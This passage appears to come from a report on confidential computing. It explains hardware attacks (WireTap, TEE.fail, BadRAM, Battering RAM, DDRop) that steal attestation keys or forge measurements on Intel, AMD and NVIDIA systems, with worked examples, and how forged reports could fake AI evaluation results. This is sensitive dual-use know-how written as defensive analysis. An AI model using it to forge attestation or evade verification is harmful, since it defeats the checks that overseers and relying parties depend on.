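where *h* is the hash of the signed message and *q* is a fixed public number. "Mod *q*" means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by *q*. Anyone with the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, which is why *x* is normally safe. If *k* leaks, anyone can solve for the private key:

*x* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *q*)

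With the made-up values *s* = 2, *k* = 158, *h* = 16 and *r* = 3, this gives *x* = (316 − 16) / 3 = 100.

The attacker gets *k* from the calculation of *r*, in which the program multiplies a public point on an elliptic curve by *k*. To save time, the program prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it copies the matching table entry to a working area in memory. The attacker knows the table, because the point is public, but doesn't know which entries the program copies.

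Suppose the program handles two bits at a time, so that the table has four entries. The attacker has found out what each entry looks like when encrypted at the address of the working area. (These ciphertexts are invented and shorter than real ones.)

| Bits of *k* | Table entry | Ciphertext in the working area |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | A4 |
| 01 | 1 | 1F |
| 10 | 2 | C8 |
| 11 | 3 | 5B |

The interposer then records C8, 1F, 5B, C8 while the program signs a message. The attacker looks these up and gets 10 01 11 10, so *k* is 158 in decimal. A real *k* is usually 256 bits long, which takes more lookups, but each one is just as easy.

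WireTap built a list of known values and their ciphertexts by writing the values to memory and recording the ciphertexts on the bus, as Keysight explains. It recovered the quoting enclave's private key in under 45 minutes from a machine that Intel's attestation scheme classed as fully trusted.

One defence they propose is for the enclave to encrypt the signature inside the quote. The attacker would then not see *r* and *s*, which the equation requires, so learning *k* would no longer be enough to calculate *x*.

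### Why a partial leak is enough

An attacker whose equipment misses part of the traffic may learn only a few bits of each *k*. This can still be enough to recover the ECDSA private key, because every signature uses the same key and the attacker can combine the bits leaked from many signatures.

Suppose the attacker learns four bits of *k* from each signature. This leaves one in 16 of the possible values of *k*. The equation pairs each value of *k* with exactly one value of *x*, so one in 16 of the possible private keys also remains. The next signature has a different *k* but the same *x*, so learning four bits of the new *k* reduces the remaining keys by another factor of 16. A 256-bit key has about 2²⁵⁶, or 16⁶⁴, possible values, so 64 signatures contain just about enough information to identify the right one.

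Cryptographers use lattice reduction, a mathematical method that can find the one private key consistent with all these partial results, because no computer could try every candidate. The method usually needs somewhat more signatures than the minimum. An operator can easily get them by running its own enclave and repeatedly requesting quotes from the quoting enclave.

An AES key is less vulnerable to partial leaks. An attacker who learns four bits of a 128-bit AES key still has 124 to find, and seeing the same four bits again doesn't help. With ECDSA, each signature uses a new random number, so each one gives the attacker new information about *x*.

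Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to attack Intel's key, so they did not have to combine signatures. The arithmetic above still matters for defenders, because a countermeasure that hides most of each *k* but leaks a few bits of it may only delay the attacker.

### Why constant-time code does not help

Constant-time code reads every table entry each time and keeps the right one, so the addresses it uses are the same for every *k*.

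As with CipherLeaks, the code still has to write the chosen entry to memory, where the interposer can capture its ciphertext. Constant-time code may even help the attacker, since a list of ciphertexts is valid for only one address and such code tends to write the chosen entry to the same address every time.

WireTap recommends that programmers mix fresh random data into each 16-byte block. They would have to do this in all code that handles secrets, including any library the program uses. The Hacker News (2025) reports that such software countermeasures are likely to be expensive.

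### Newer servers and a more powerful key

On 22 October 2025, Keysight wrote that WireTap and Battering RAM, an attack from the same period that alters memory traffic, did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. Neither attack could be tested on TDX servers, because those servers use DDR5 and the interposers built for the attacks only fitted DDR4. Six days later, Intel and AMD published their bulletins on TEE.fail. Intel (2025) names the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

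Chuang and colleagues built their DDR5 interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers not designed for this purpose. Their equipment could observe only one memory channel, whereas Intel requires at least eight memory modules to activate SGX or TDX, which on DDR5 means 16 separate channels.

They therefore worked out how the processor distributes addresses among the modules and changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on the channel they could see. They also emptied the cache to force that data onto the bus. To start recording at the right moment, they controlled the enclave's execution with a controlled-channel attack, a technique Xu and colleagues introduced in 2015.

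TEE.fail extracted the key that the Provisioning Certification Enclave uses to certify the attestation keys on its machine. Intel issues a certificate for this certification key, and the quoting enclave signs quotes with an attestation key that it certifies. WireTap extracted the attestation key, but an attacker with the certification key can generate and certify new attestation keys at will. SGX and TDX both depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, so one stolen certification key is enough to forge reports for both.

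The researchers fully extracted an attestation key from a TDX machine that had Intel's best attestation status, "UpToDate". They believe they are the first to do so.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity does not in principle prevent this kind of attack, because a passive interposer does not alter the memory traffic. Intel claims only that this mode helps against attacks like Battering RAM, although Keysight's article gives the impression that it fixes the flaw behind both WireTap and Battering RAM.

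Intel has indicated to the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, so no patch is coming. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on using organisations' endorsements to guard against physical attacks, concludes that waiting for a hardware fix is unrealistic.

 

This matters to relying parties because a TCB recovery needs a patch that distinguishes repaired machines from unrepaired ones. Without such a patch, vulnerable servers keep their "UpToDate" status, and Imamura's rule that developers must rerun audits after a TCB recovery would never apply.

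### Why hiding ciphertext from software does not hide it from the bus

AMD's Ciphertext Hiding prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext through the processor. The memory modules still store that ciphertext, so it travels along the bus, where an interposer can read it directly.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on a Zen 5 server with Ciphertext Hiding switched on. They recovered ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL, whose signing code is fully constant-time, while it ran inside a confidential VM. CipherLeaks had attacked the same cryptographic library in 2021.

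The AMD result is narrower than the Intel result. AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with its own key, and the researchers instead took keys from software inside the virtual machine. Shen and Qin draw the same distinction, summarising the results as the theft of Intel's certification key and the return of ciphertext side channels on AMD.

Keys inside the virtual machine can still be valuable. A program might generate a signing key pair when it starts, bind the public key to its attestation report, and sign each evaluation result with the private key. An operator who extracted the private key could sign false results in the program's name. Because the attestation report would be genuine, the relying party would have no reason to doubt the signatures.

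### What the stolen keys allowed in deployed services

The researchers tried their keys on several blockchain services. Many of these services let any computer that passes attestation join, wherever it is. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume the operator keeps the server secure, but these services use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator.

Phala and the Secret Network run smart contracts, programs that a blockchain's computers execute jointly, and keep the contracts' data private. WireTap forged quotes in its own quoting enclave, obtained the keys that encrypt this data, and could decrypt it across each network. Secret had blocked vulnerable chips after the ÆPIC Leak incident, but this did not stop an attack that used a key from a fully trusted machine.

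Members of Crust, a blockchain-based storage system, have to prove that they are storing data. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers faked these proofs by combining the stolen key with a modified enclave. Of the demonstrations, this is the closest to a forged safety result. A Crust member has a reason to claim work it has not done, and a developer may have a reason to claim a test score its model did not achieve. In both cases, others accept the claim because of the signature.

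In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, which uses TDX to protect part of the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars in value every month. Companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks of transactions can profit from seeing the transactions early. For example, a company that sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price, which traders call frontrunning. BuilderNet is supposed to prevent this by assembling blocks inside confidential VMs. The paper showed how a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and frontrun its users without detection.

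The same forged TDX reports also let the researchers pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running AI workloads without any protection.

The researchers attacked Secret again, this time without a forged report, by using the interposer to read the private key of one member computer's enclave. With that key they obtained the master key that all members share. Better protection for Intel's own enclaves would not have prevented this. An evaluation system has the same weakness if, like *Attestable Audits*, it has the TEE generate a key pair to receive the secret test. Anyone who reads the private key from memory can then read the test.

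### How much the attacks demand

The attacker has to open the machine, fit the interposer and modify the system software. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail also involves soldering the device to a memory module. A customer's program running on someone else's cloud server cannot do any of this. Shen and Qin still judge that attacks on memory generally require less of an attacker than fault injection, such as the 2021 voltage attack on AMD's security processor.

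The interposer also cannot read everything in memory. Sixteen bytes hold 32 of the 4-bit weights of a compressed language model, which together can take 2¹²⁸ different values, too many for an attacker to list and look up. But if the owner of the weights sends them to any machine that passes attestation, an attacker with a forged report can receive them on a machine with no TEE and read them there.

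A dishonest operator can prepare the attack on its own premises, whenever it chooses, and needs to succeed only once. It can then remove the interposer and keep forging reports with the key, so someone who inspects the server later might find nothing.

The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is weak reassurance, because a passive interposer leaves the data in memory unchanged and a quote signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one.

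## What can an attacker do by altering memory traffic?

An attacker who interferes with the traffic between a processor and its memory can make a TEE read old or misplaced data. The attacker can then make a genuine server sign a false attestation report and, on some processors, read a TEE's memory. A group of researchers centred on KU Leuven, a Belgian university, has demonstrated three such attacks since 2024. Battering RAM got around the fix for BadRAM, and DDRop works on newer memory that blocks Battering RAM.

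| Attack | Made public | Memory | Cost of parts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, from start-up on |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Creates such double addresses while the server is running |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Makes chosen writes vanish, so that old data stays in place |

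All three attacks exploit the lack of freshness in current memory encryption.

### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

Every memory module carries a configuration chip that records its speed, capacity and other details. When a server starts, its BIOS reads this chip and sets up the memory accordingly. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, many servers accept the information without checking it, and no digital signature protects it against changes.

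In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed a memory module's configuration chip so that the module reported more memory than it had. Suppose a module has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, but its configuration chip reports 16. The processor then also uses addresses 8 to 15. It sends each address in binary, and a module with eight cells responds only to the last three digits. Address 11 is 1011 in binary, and its last three digits are 011, or 3, so addresses 3 and 11 lead to the same cell. Engineers call the extra address an alias.

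Suppose cell 3 belongs to a confidential VM on an AMD server. The reverse map table, which records who owns each page of memory, stops the hypervisor from writing to address 3. It doesn't block address 11, because no VM owns it. The hypervisor can use address 11 to copy the VM's ciphertext and put it back after the VM has written something new. The VM then reads the old value, which is the replay that AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent.

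The most serious use of BadRAM, described in Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*, was against attestation. The attacker uses an alias to copy the measurement that AMD's hardware has stored for a genuine virtual machine. The attacker then starts a virtual machine with a backdoor, which gets a different measurement, and overwrites that measurement with the copy. The backdoored machine's attestation report passes the relying party's checks. Fabricked later made the same swap without touching the memory modules.

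SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment at $10, and the attacker needs access to the module only once. The industry's specifications include a write lock for the configuration chip, but heise online reports that some manufacturers leave it out and that the researchers found the lock easy to override. An attacker could also change the BIOS instead of the module. heise online expects digital signatures to prevent this on servers, although AMD's threat model does not assume that the BIOS is trustworthy.

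In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham universities described a version for consumer PCs that needs no physical access. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) explains that software with administrator rights can rewrite the configuration chip on many consumer modules. The researchers estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory. They used the aliases to bypass Windows 11 protections that Microsoft built to withstand administrators. Microsoft has issued mitigations, according to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access*. The researchers attacked Windows PCs, not server TEEs, so it remains unclear how many server modules have the same weakness, which would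 let an operator carry out the attack without opening the server.

### Why Intel's newer TEEs resisted BadRAM

*Rogue Memory*, the BadRAM researchers' own account of their attack, reports that TDX and the server version of SGX already had two defences against aliases. When the server starts, trusted firmware checks the protected memory for them. The hardware also stores extra information with the data to track which addresses are protected. If the hypervisor writes to a protected cell through an alias, this information changes, so the TEE can detect that outside software has interfered.

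heise online reports that on SGX and TDX the attack revealed only the pattern of a program's writes, not the data. The defences in *Rogue Memory* suggest that this leak mainly concerns early SGX. That version lacked the start-up check, but its counter tree would have detected any replay.

AMD registered BadRAM as a vulnerability, and KU Leuven says that both Intel and AMD have since issued software fixes. The fixes check for aliases at start-up. Such a check could write a different value to every address and then read them all back. In the example above, address 3 would return the value written to address 11, exposing the alias. The fixes are in firmware, so a relying party can refuse attestation reports from servers with older versions.

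However, a check at start-up can only find aliases that exist at that moment.

### Battering RAM: creating aliases after the check

Battering RAM uses an interposer, which The Hacker News describes as a board with simple switches that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. During start-up, the board passes every signal through unchanged until the check is over. The attacker later turns on a switch, and the board begins to redirect protected addresses to other places in memory. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, describes these run-time aliases as a new technique that defeats the firmware fixes for BadRAM.

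On SGX, Battering RAM let the researchers read any data in a victim's enclave and write their own data into it. This goes further than WireTap, which could recognise only values from a list prepared beforehand.

An attacker with an interposer on the memory bus can read and write a victim enclave's memory because server SGX encrypts the memory of all enclaves with the same key, so the ciphertext depends only on the data and its address. Suppose the victim's enclave writes a secret to address 100, and the interposer diverts the ciphertext to a spare memory location. The operating system later reassigns address 100 to an enclave that the attacker wrote. When this enclave reads address 100, the interposer fetches the diverted ciphertext. Because the key and address are the same, the processor decrypts the secret and returns it to the attacker's enclave. To write to the victim's memory, the attacker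 uses the same method to move ciphertext from the attacker's enclave into the victim's.

Battering RAM also works against Intel's SGX enclaves. The researchers used it to extract a provisioning key, which a chip uses to prove to Intel that it is genuine when it sets up its attestation credentials. Intel acknowledges that both Battering RAM and WireTap can expose SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM therefore gives an attacker the same power over SGX as the earlier key thefts did.

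AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so ciphertext moved into another virtual machine decrypts to nonsense. The attacker can still replay a virtual machine's own old data and swap measurements, as in BadRAM. The Hacker News reports that the researchers bypassed AMD's fix for BadRAM and could add backdoors to a virtual machine without arousing suspicion. The DDR4 interposer did not fit TDX servers.

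KU Leuven says that someone with access to the server's motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. This presumably means no trace in the server's software or logs, since anyone who opened the server while the interposer was installed could see it.

AMD had fixed BadRAM, but it announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it would not release a mitigation for the new attack, saying that SEV-SNP's threat model excludes such attacks. Intel also called the attack out of scope. The cryptographic integrity mode that Intel suggests against aliases needs a newer processor with DDR5 memory, so the owner of a vulnerable server would have to buy a new machine. The researchers think a real solution would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

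### DDRop: making a write disappear

Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses is impractical on DDR5 because DDR5 modules receive addresses and commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that instead drops chosen writes.

A memory module ignores a command that arrives damaged and normally reports the error to the processor. DDRop damages the command for a chosen write and blocks the error report. The module discards the write, and the processor continues as though the write had succeeded. If a program changes a score from 60 to 40 and the interposer drops that write, the program will still get 60 when it next reads the score from memory.

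DDRop gives the attacker less freedom than an alias, which lets them save ciphertext and put it back at any later time. With DDRop, they can only keep what the memory already holds, so any useful data must be in place before the processor tries to overwrite it.

The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. Installation takes a few minutes on a single visit, after which the attacker controls everything through software. An operator already has the access this requires. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get it, including data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit and governments that can compel a company to cooperate.

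The device also runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas TEE.fail's interposer needed a slower bus. WireTap's proposed defence, enforcing higher bus speeds, would therefore not stop DDRop.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the researchers believe DDRop is the first attack to alter DDR5 traffic and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

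### How dropped writes give access to TDX memory

TDX keeps each confidential VM's page table, which records where the VM's pages are, in ordinary memory. It encrypts the table with that VM's key and allows only the TDX module to change it. When the hypervisor adds a page to the table, the TDX module first fills the new page with empty entries.

The attacker starts their own confidential VM and uses DDRop to drop these writes, so the new page still contains ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier. The processor decrypts it into table entries that the attacker chose. These entries let the attacker's VM use any physical address in the server, including memory that belongs to other VMs and the records that the TDX module keeps about them. This step works every time and doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

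De Meulemeester and colleagues then used this access to switch on a victim's debug mode and to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. These two attacks have very different consequences for a relying party.

### Switching on a victim's debug mode

Like SEV-SNP, TDX has a debug mode that lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory. TDX records the mode in one bit of the virtual machine's settings.

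The attacker's virtual machine can overwrite these settings but cannot choose their new values. The processor encrypts the attacker's writes with one key and later decrypts the settings with another, so they turn into random-looking data. As with Fabricked, the debug bit has a 50 per cent chance of being on. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

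which is about 97 per cent after five attempts and 99.9 per cent after ten. Once the bit is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in readable form and restores the original encrypted settings. The victim keeps running and its attestation status does not change.

This attack works only in logical integrity mode, which is TDX's default. The attacker writes from a confidential VM, so the bit that marks the line's ownership stays correct. In cryptographic integrity mode, a line written under the attacker's key fails the authentication check when the processor reads it under another key.

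### Giving a rogue virtual machine a trusted measurement

When a confidential VM starts, the TDX module stores the VM's measurement among its settings. It later copies this measurement into attestation reports without recomputing it. In the DDRop attack, the operator starts a VM with any software, then replaces the stored measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then returns a valid report that contains the false measurement.

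In this attack, the operator changes the settings of its own virtual machine from inside that virtual machine, so the processor encrypts and decrypts them with the same key. The operator can therefore write exactly the measurement it wants without guessing.

Cryptographic integrity does not prevent this either, because the processor computes a correct authentication code for the new measurement. When a write is dropped, the old data also passes the check because it still matches its old code.

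A relying party that insists on cryptographic integrity is therefore only partly protected. The mode protects an honest customer's virtual machine from having its debug mode switched on by the operator. It does not protect the relying party from an operator that starts a rogue virtual machine and presents it as a trusted one, because there is then no victim whose key differs from the attacker's.

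### The results on AMD

DDRop also works on SEV-SNP, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes its effect there as more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues say they can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, whose memory encryption also lacks freshness. They claim forged attestation reports only for TDX.

This does not make AMD's attestation safer overall. BadRAM and Battering RAM forged AMD's reports, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes forging valid SEV-SNP reports without an interposer. However, AMD can patch attacks like Mior with new firmware. SC Media reports that DDRop has no simple software patch, and that Intel and AMD consider it outside their threat models because it requires physical access.

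The ACM CCS conference has accepted the DDRop paper for November 2026. The researchers have published the device's designs and code, which other laboratories can use to check the results and dishonest operators can use for attacks.

### How a forged measurement differs from a stolen key

An attacker can forge a measurement without learning the attestation key. They change the measurement inside the server before the report is signed, and the server's own trusted hardware or software then signs the report as usual. An attacker who has stolen the key can sign any report on an ordinary computer.

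| | Stolen key | Forged measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the false report | The attacker, on any computer | The genuine server |
| Is the stated patch level true? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Does the attacker still need the server? | No | Yes |
| Can the attacker pass the ability on to others? | Yes, by copying the key | Only by giving them access to the server |
| Does a list of leaked keys help? | Yes, once someone has discovered the theft | No, because no key has leaked |

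The attacker does not need to forge the report's free data, because the program in the TEE chooses that data and the attacker chose the program. A rogue virtual machine can put a relying party's nonce and an invented test score into the report, and the relying party will attribute both to the trusted program whose measurement it sees.

Revoking leaked keys does not protect against a forged measurement, because the key that signed the report has not leaked. Replacing that key would not help either, since the server would sign the next false report with the new one.

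Requiring a newer patch level works against a forged measurement only if a patch exists. A relying party can use this requirement to exclude servers that lack the fix for BadRAM, but not a server with a DDRop interposer, because that server may have every update Intel has released.

A forged measurement has disadvantages for the attacker compared with a stolen key. The attacker must repeat the work for each rogue virtual machine, and the interposer must be in the server during the attack, when an inspector who opened the server could find it.

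These disadvantages hardly matter to a developer that wants to fake one good test result, because it needs only one server and one false report. If someone discovered the forgery, Intel could revoke that server's certificate, but the developer could then move the interposer to another server in a few minutes.

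## How well does confidential computing on GPUs hold up?

NVIDIA designed its confidential mode to protect a model's weights while a GPU is using them. Independent researchers found that the mode leaks side information, but they could not inspect the path the weights take to the GPU. TEE.fail bypassed the mode by forging the attestation report of the CPU that works with the GPU, without attacking the GPU itself.

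### How the H100 protects a workload

NVIDIA has published only outlines of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, using patents, the public parts of NVIDIA's driver source code, and experiments on an H100.

The protection begins with the GPU's firmware. The H100 contains several small controllers, including a security processor that starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the controller that will manage the GPU. An operator can install altered firmware, but it should fail this check and never run.

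The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM then opens an encrypted session with the managing controller. The two sides agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Thirty-two belong to the copy engines, the circuits that move data into and out of the GPU. Each of the eight engines has one pair of keys for the operating system and another for ordinary programs, with one key in each pair for incoming data and one for outgoing data.

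A firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole register space from the host, about 4.2 million fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a value. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02 per cent) did, and almost all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the 1,042 exposed fields are harmless. They asked NVIDIA to explain why the host needs them.

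Before the VM sends the GPU anything secret, it checks the GPU's attestation report. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into every GPU at the factory. The GPU derives its attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for that key with the identity key. Software in the VM traces the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server that none has been revoked. It then requests the report, which has room for 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares these measurements with the correct values published by NVIDIA. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

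A matching measurement shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved. Most of that firmware is closed source, so an auditor has to trust NVIDIA's description of what it does.

The H100 cannot read the VM's private memory because the processor encrypts it with a key that the GPU doesn't have. To send the weights, the VM encrypts them with a session key and places them in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all read. A copy engine fetches the data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, and decrypts it inside the GPU's protected memory. The GPU returns results the same way.

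The copy engines also use a counter that increases with every transfer. Suppose the VM sends two batches of test questions, encrypted with counter values 1 and 2. If the host replaces the second batch with a copy of the first, the GPU checks it against counter value 2 and the check fails. The connection to the GPU therefore has freshness, which the memory encryption of current processors lacks.

### What the H100 leaves unencrypted

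The H100's memory holds the weights unencrypted, because the GPU has to compute with them. This memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, so an attacker has no socket in which to fit an interposer like those of WireTap or DDRop. They would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside. Gu and colleagues say this carries a high risk of destroying the chip, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

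Chip makers also excluded attacks on the memory bus as too difficult, and those attacks have since come to cost less than $1,000. The comparison is limited because the bus attacks relied on memory modules that anyone can unplug. But an operator with thousands of GPUs could afford to ruin a few while learning how to open them.

The links between GPUs are a more accessible weak point. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, and the H100s that Gu and colleagues used have 80 GB of memory each, so it needs at least two of them. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection, often through separate switch chips.

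At first, confidential mode allowed only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode for several GPUs that encrypts data on PCIe but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. An attacker who could tap NVLink or its switches might read or change the intermediate results of a model split across several GPUs. Gu and colleagues discuss this risk but did not test it, because their machine supported only one GPU per confidential VM.

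Measurements on Intel processors give an idea of how much such encryption can slow computation. Intel encrypts the link between two processors in the same server. When Chrapek and colleagues ran a language model across two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12 and 24 per cent, roughly twice its level on one processor. They attribute this partly to the encryption and partly to drivers that place data in the wrong processor's memory.

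NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, should close part of the gap. Gu and colleagues expected it to encrypt NVLink and to add trusted I/O, which lets a GPU read a VM's private memory directly over an encrypted connection. Trusted I/O has taken longer to arrive than the hardware. Both generations still relied on staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, according to release notes cited by Gu and colleagues. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe connection in February 2026.

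Trusted I/O would make confidential mode faster and simpler, but it would require the VM to trust the GPU more. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could then expose the VM's private memory as well as the data the VM chooses to send.

Gu and colleagues do not list encryption of the GPU's own memory among the changes they expect from Blackwell. A relying party should not assume that Blackwell encrypts this memory without a specific statement from NVIDIA.

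### What the independent analysis found

Gu and colleagues used a server with eight H100s and AMD processors running SEV-SNP, and attached one of the GPUs to a confidential VM. They modified the public parts of NVIDIA's driver to record what it sent to the GPU. For the closed parts, they replaced an encryption library with their own version and logged each use of it. They also inspected the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a malicious operator could.

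Researchers found six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU. The table lists what someone who controls the host could learn or change on each route.

| What travels | Protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands and replies | Encrypted contents | Position, number and status of commands; an attacker can change the queue positions |
| Data copied by the managing controller | Encrypted | Rough size of a transfer, through timing |
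| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted | When an error occurs |
| Commands that manage memory shared by VM and GPU | Signed during set-up, encrypted afterwards | Queue positions and completion signals during set-up |
| Commands to erase GPU memory | Signed but not encrypted | The commands themselves; an attacker can change the completion signals |
| Weights, test data and GPU programs | Probably encrypted | Unknown |

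The most worrying weakness is that the driver encrypts the contents of each management command but not the records that determine which command the GPU reads next. An operator who changes those records might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues say that this could partly undermine the integrity of a computation, but they did not demonstrate an attack that changes a program's result.

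The timing leak is minor. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. An observer could use this difference to tell large transfers from small ones, but would learn little about their contents.

The erasure commands overwrite memory that a program no longer needs. The engine that runs them can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it reports completion with an unprotected signal. A forged signal could lead the driver to treat memory as erased before it has been. The damage should be limited, because the GPU is also designed to wipe its memory and delete the session keys before the host can see that memory.

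The last row matters most to a model's owner, but the researchers know least about it. Weights, test data and GPU programs travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running computations on its GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA fetch the keys needed to encrypt this traffic and inferred that it does, but they could not confirm that it encrypts everything. Their analysis is therefore much stronger evidence about management traffic than about the weights.

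The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper does not mention a reply. NVIDIA has since assigned two dedicated keys to the erasure commands. One is still unused, and the researchers think NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt those commands. They do not say whether the change was related to their report.

### How TEE.fail passed GPU attestation without any protection

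NVIDIA's design assumes that a genuine confidential VM controls the GPU. The VM holds the session keys, checks the GPU's attestation report and configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protection. For example, an operator who turns on a VM's debug mode with DDRop or Mior can read model weights in the VM's memory before they reach the GPU.

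TEE.fail demonstrated that AI workloads running outside any TEE could still pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation, using a TDX report forged with a stolen Intel key. The attack did not require breaking into a VM. The Gemini pilot also relied on TDX with an NVIDIA GPU.

The forgery worked because nothing firmly ties the two attestation reports together. The processor's report shows that a confidential VM started with certain software. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware. Neither proves that this VM is using this GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's report lists the GPU's firmware, driver and settings, but nothing that identifies a VM. When the VM checks the GPU, the GPU does not check the VM in return.

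A relying party normally depends on the software in the VM to verify the GPU. The measurement in the processor's report identifies the program that is running, and the program's code shows that it checks a GPU's report before sending that GPU any work. This reasoning fails if someone has forged the processor's report, because the program may not be running anywhere.

Suppose a dishonest operator has two computers. The first has an H100 in confidential mode, and the second has an ordinary processor and GPU. The operator runs the model on the second computer and signs a false TDX report for it. The operator then gets a genuine GPU report from the first computer and sends both reports to the relying party. Each report passes its own checks, even though the H100 never ran the model.

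If the GPU report identified the VM using the GPU, the operator could not borrow a report in this way. However, the operator could still run the workload on the H100 from an unprotected computer, using the forged TDX report to present that computer as a confidential VM. The unprotected computer would open the encrypted session with the H100, so the operator would hold the session keys and could read everything sent to the GPU.

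A relying party that checks both the CPU and GPU attestation reports still depends on the CPU's attestation key staying secret, so GPU attestation is not an independent check on a dishonest operator.

### Leaks between GPUs that share a link

Many studies of GPU leakage involve customers who share a server without using confidential mode. These leaks do not break a TEE, because no TEE was protecting the victim, but they can suggest what to test in confidential mode, especially where the same hardware is still shared.

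In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink on two older GPUs, the P100 and the V100. These GPUs lack confidential mode, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100. In their main attack, a spy program on one GPU shares an NVLink connection with a victim on another. The spy times its own transfers, which slow down when the victim is using the link. Where the driver allows it, the spy also reads NVIDIA's traffic counters, whose totals include other users' traffic.

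The researchers trained a classifier to recognise 18 scientific and machine learning programs from these measurements. With two GPUs, it reached an F1 score of 97.78 per cent. (An F1 score combines missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100.) Timing alone gave 96.77 per cent. Larger systems were harder to spy on. When the victim used eight GPUs on Google's cloud, the best score from timing alone fell to about 73 per cent.

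The leak also crossed the boundary between virtual machines. On Google's cloud, a spy in one VM identified which 3D character a victim in another VM was rendering, with an F1 score above 88 per cent. The VMs did not communicate, but an unused NVLink connected their separate GPUs. NVIDIA had already released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters, but the spy could get around it by installing an older driver in its own VM.

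Encrypting NVLink on Blackwell would hide the data but not how much of it moves or when. A similar leak could therefore survive encryption, although the experiments on older GPUs cannot show whether it does.

### Leaks through a shared driver

The GH200 combines an Arm processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. It can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, and NVIDIA advertises the isolation between them as complete. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two ways to spy on one partition from another.

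Their attacks did not test confidential mode. The customers were in containers, which separate programs but share one operating system and one NVIDIA driver. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside each customer's VM. The GH200's Arm processor also lacks both TDX and SEV-SNP, which the H100's confidential mode normally relies on.

The attacks exploit how the GH200 moves data between the processor's memory and the GPU's. Hardware counters record how often the GPU accesses data in the processor's memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the data into GPU memory, where the GPU can reach it faster. The partitions share both the counters and the driver. A spy can repeatedly trigger moves of its own data and time them. The moves take longer when another customer is keeping the driver busy.

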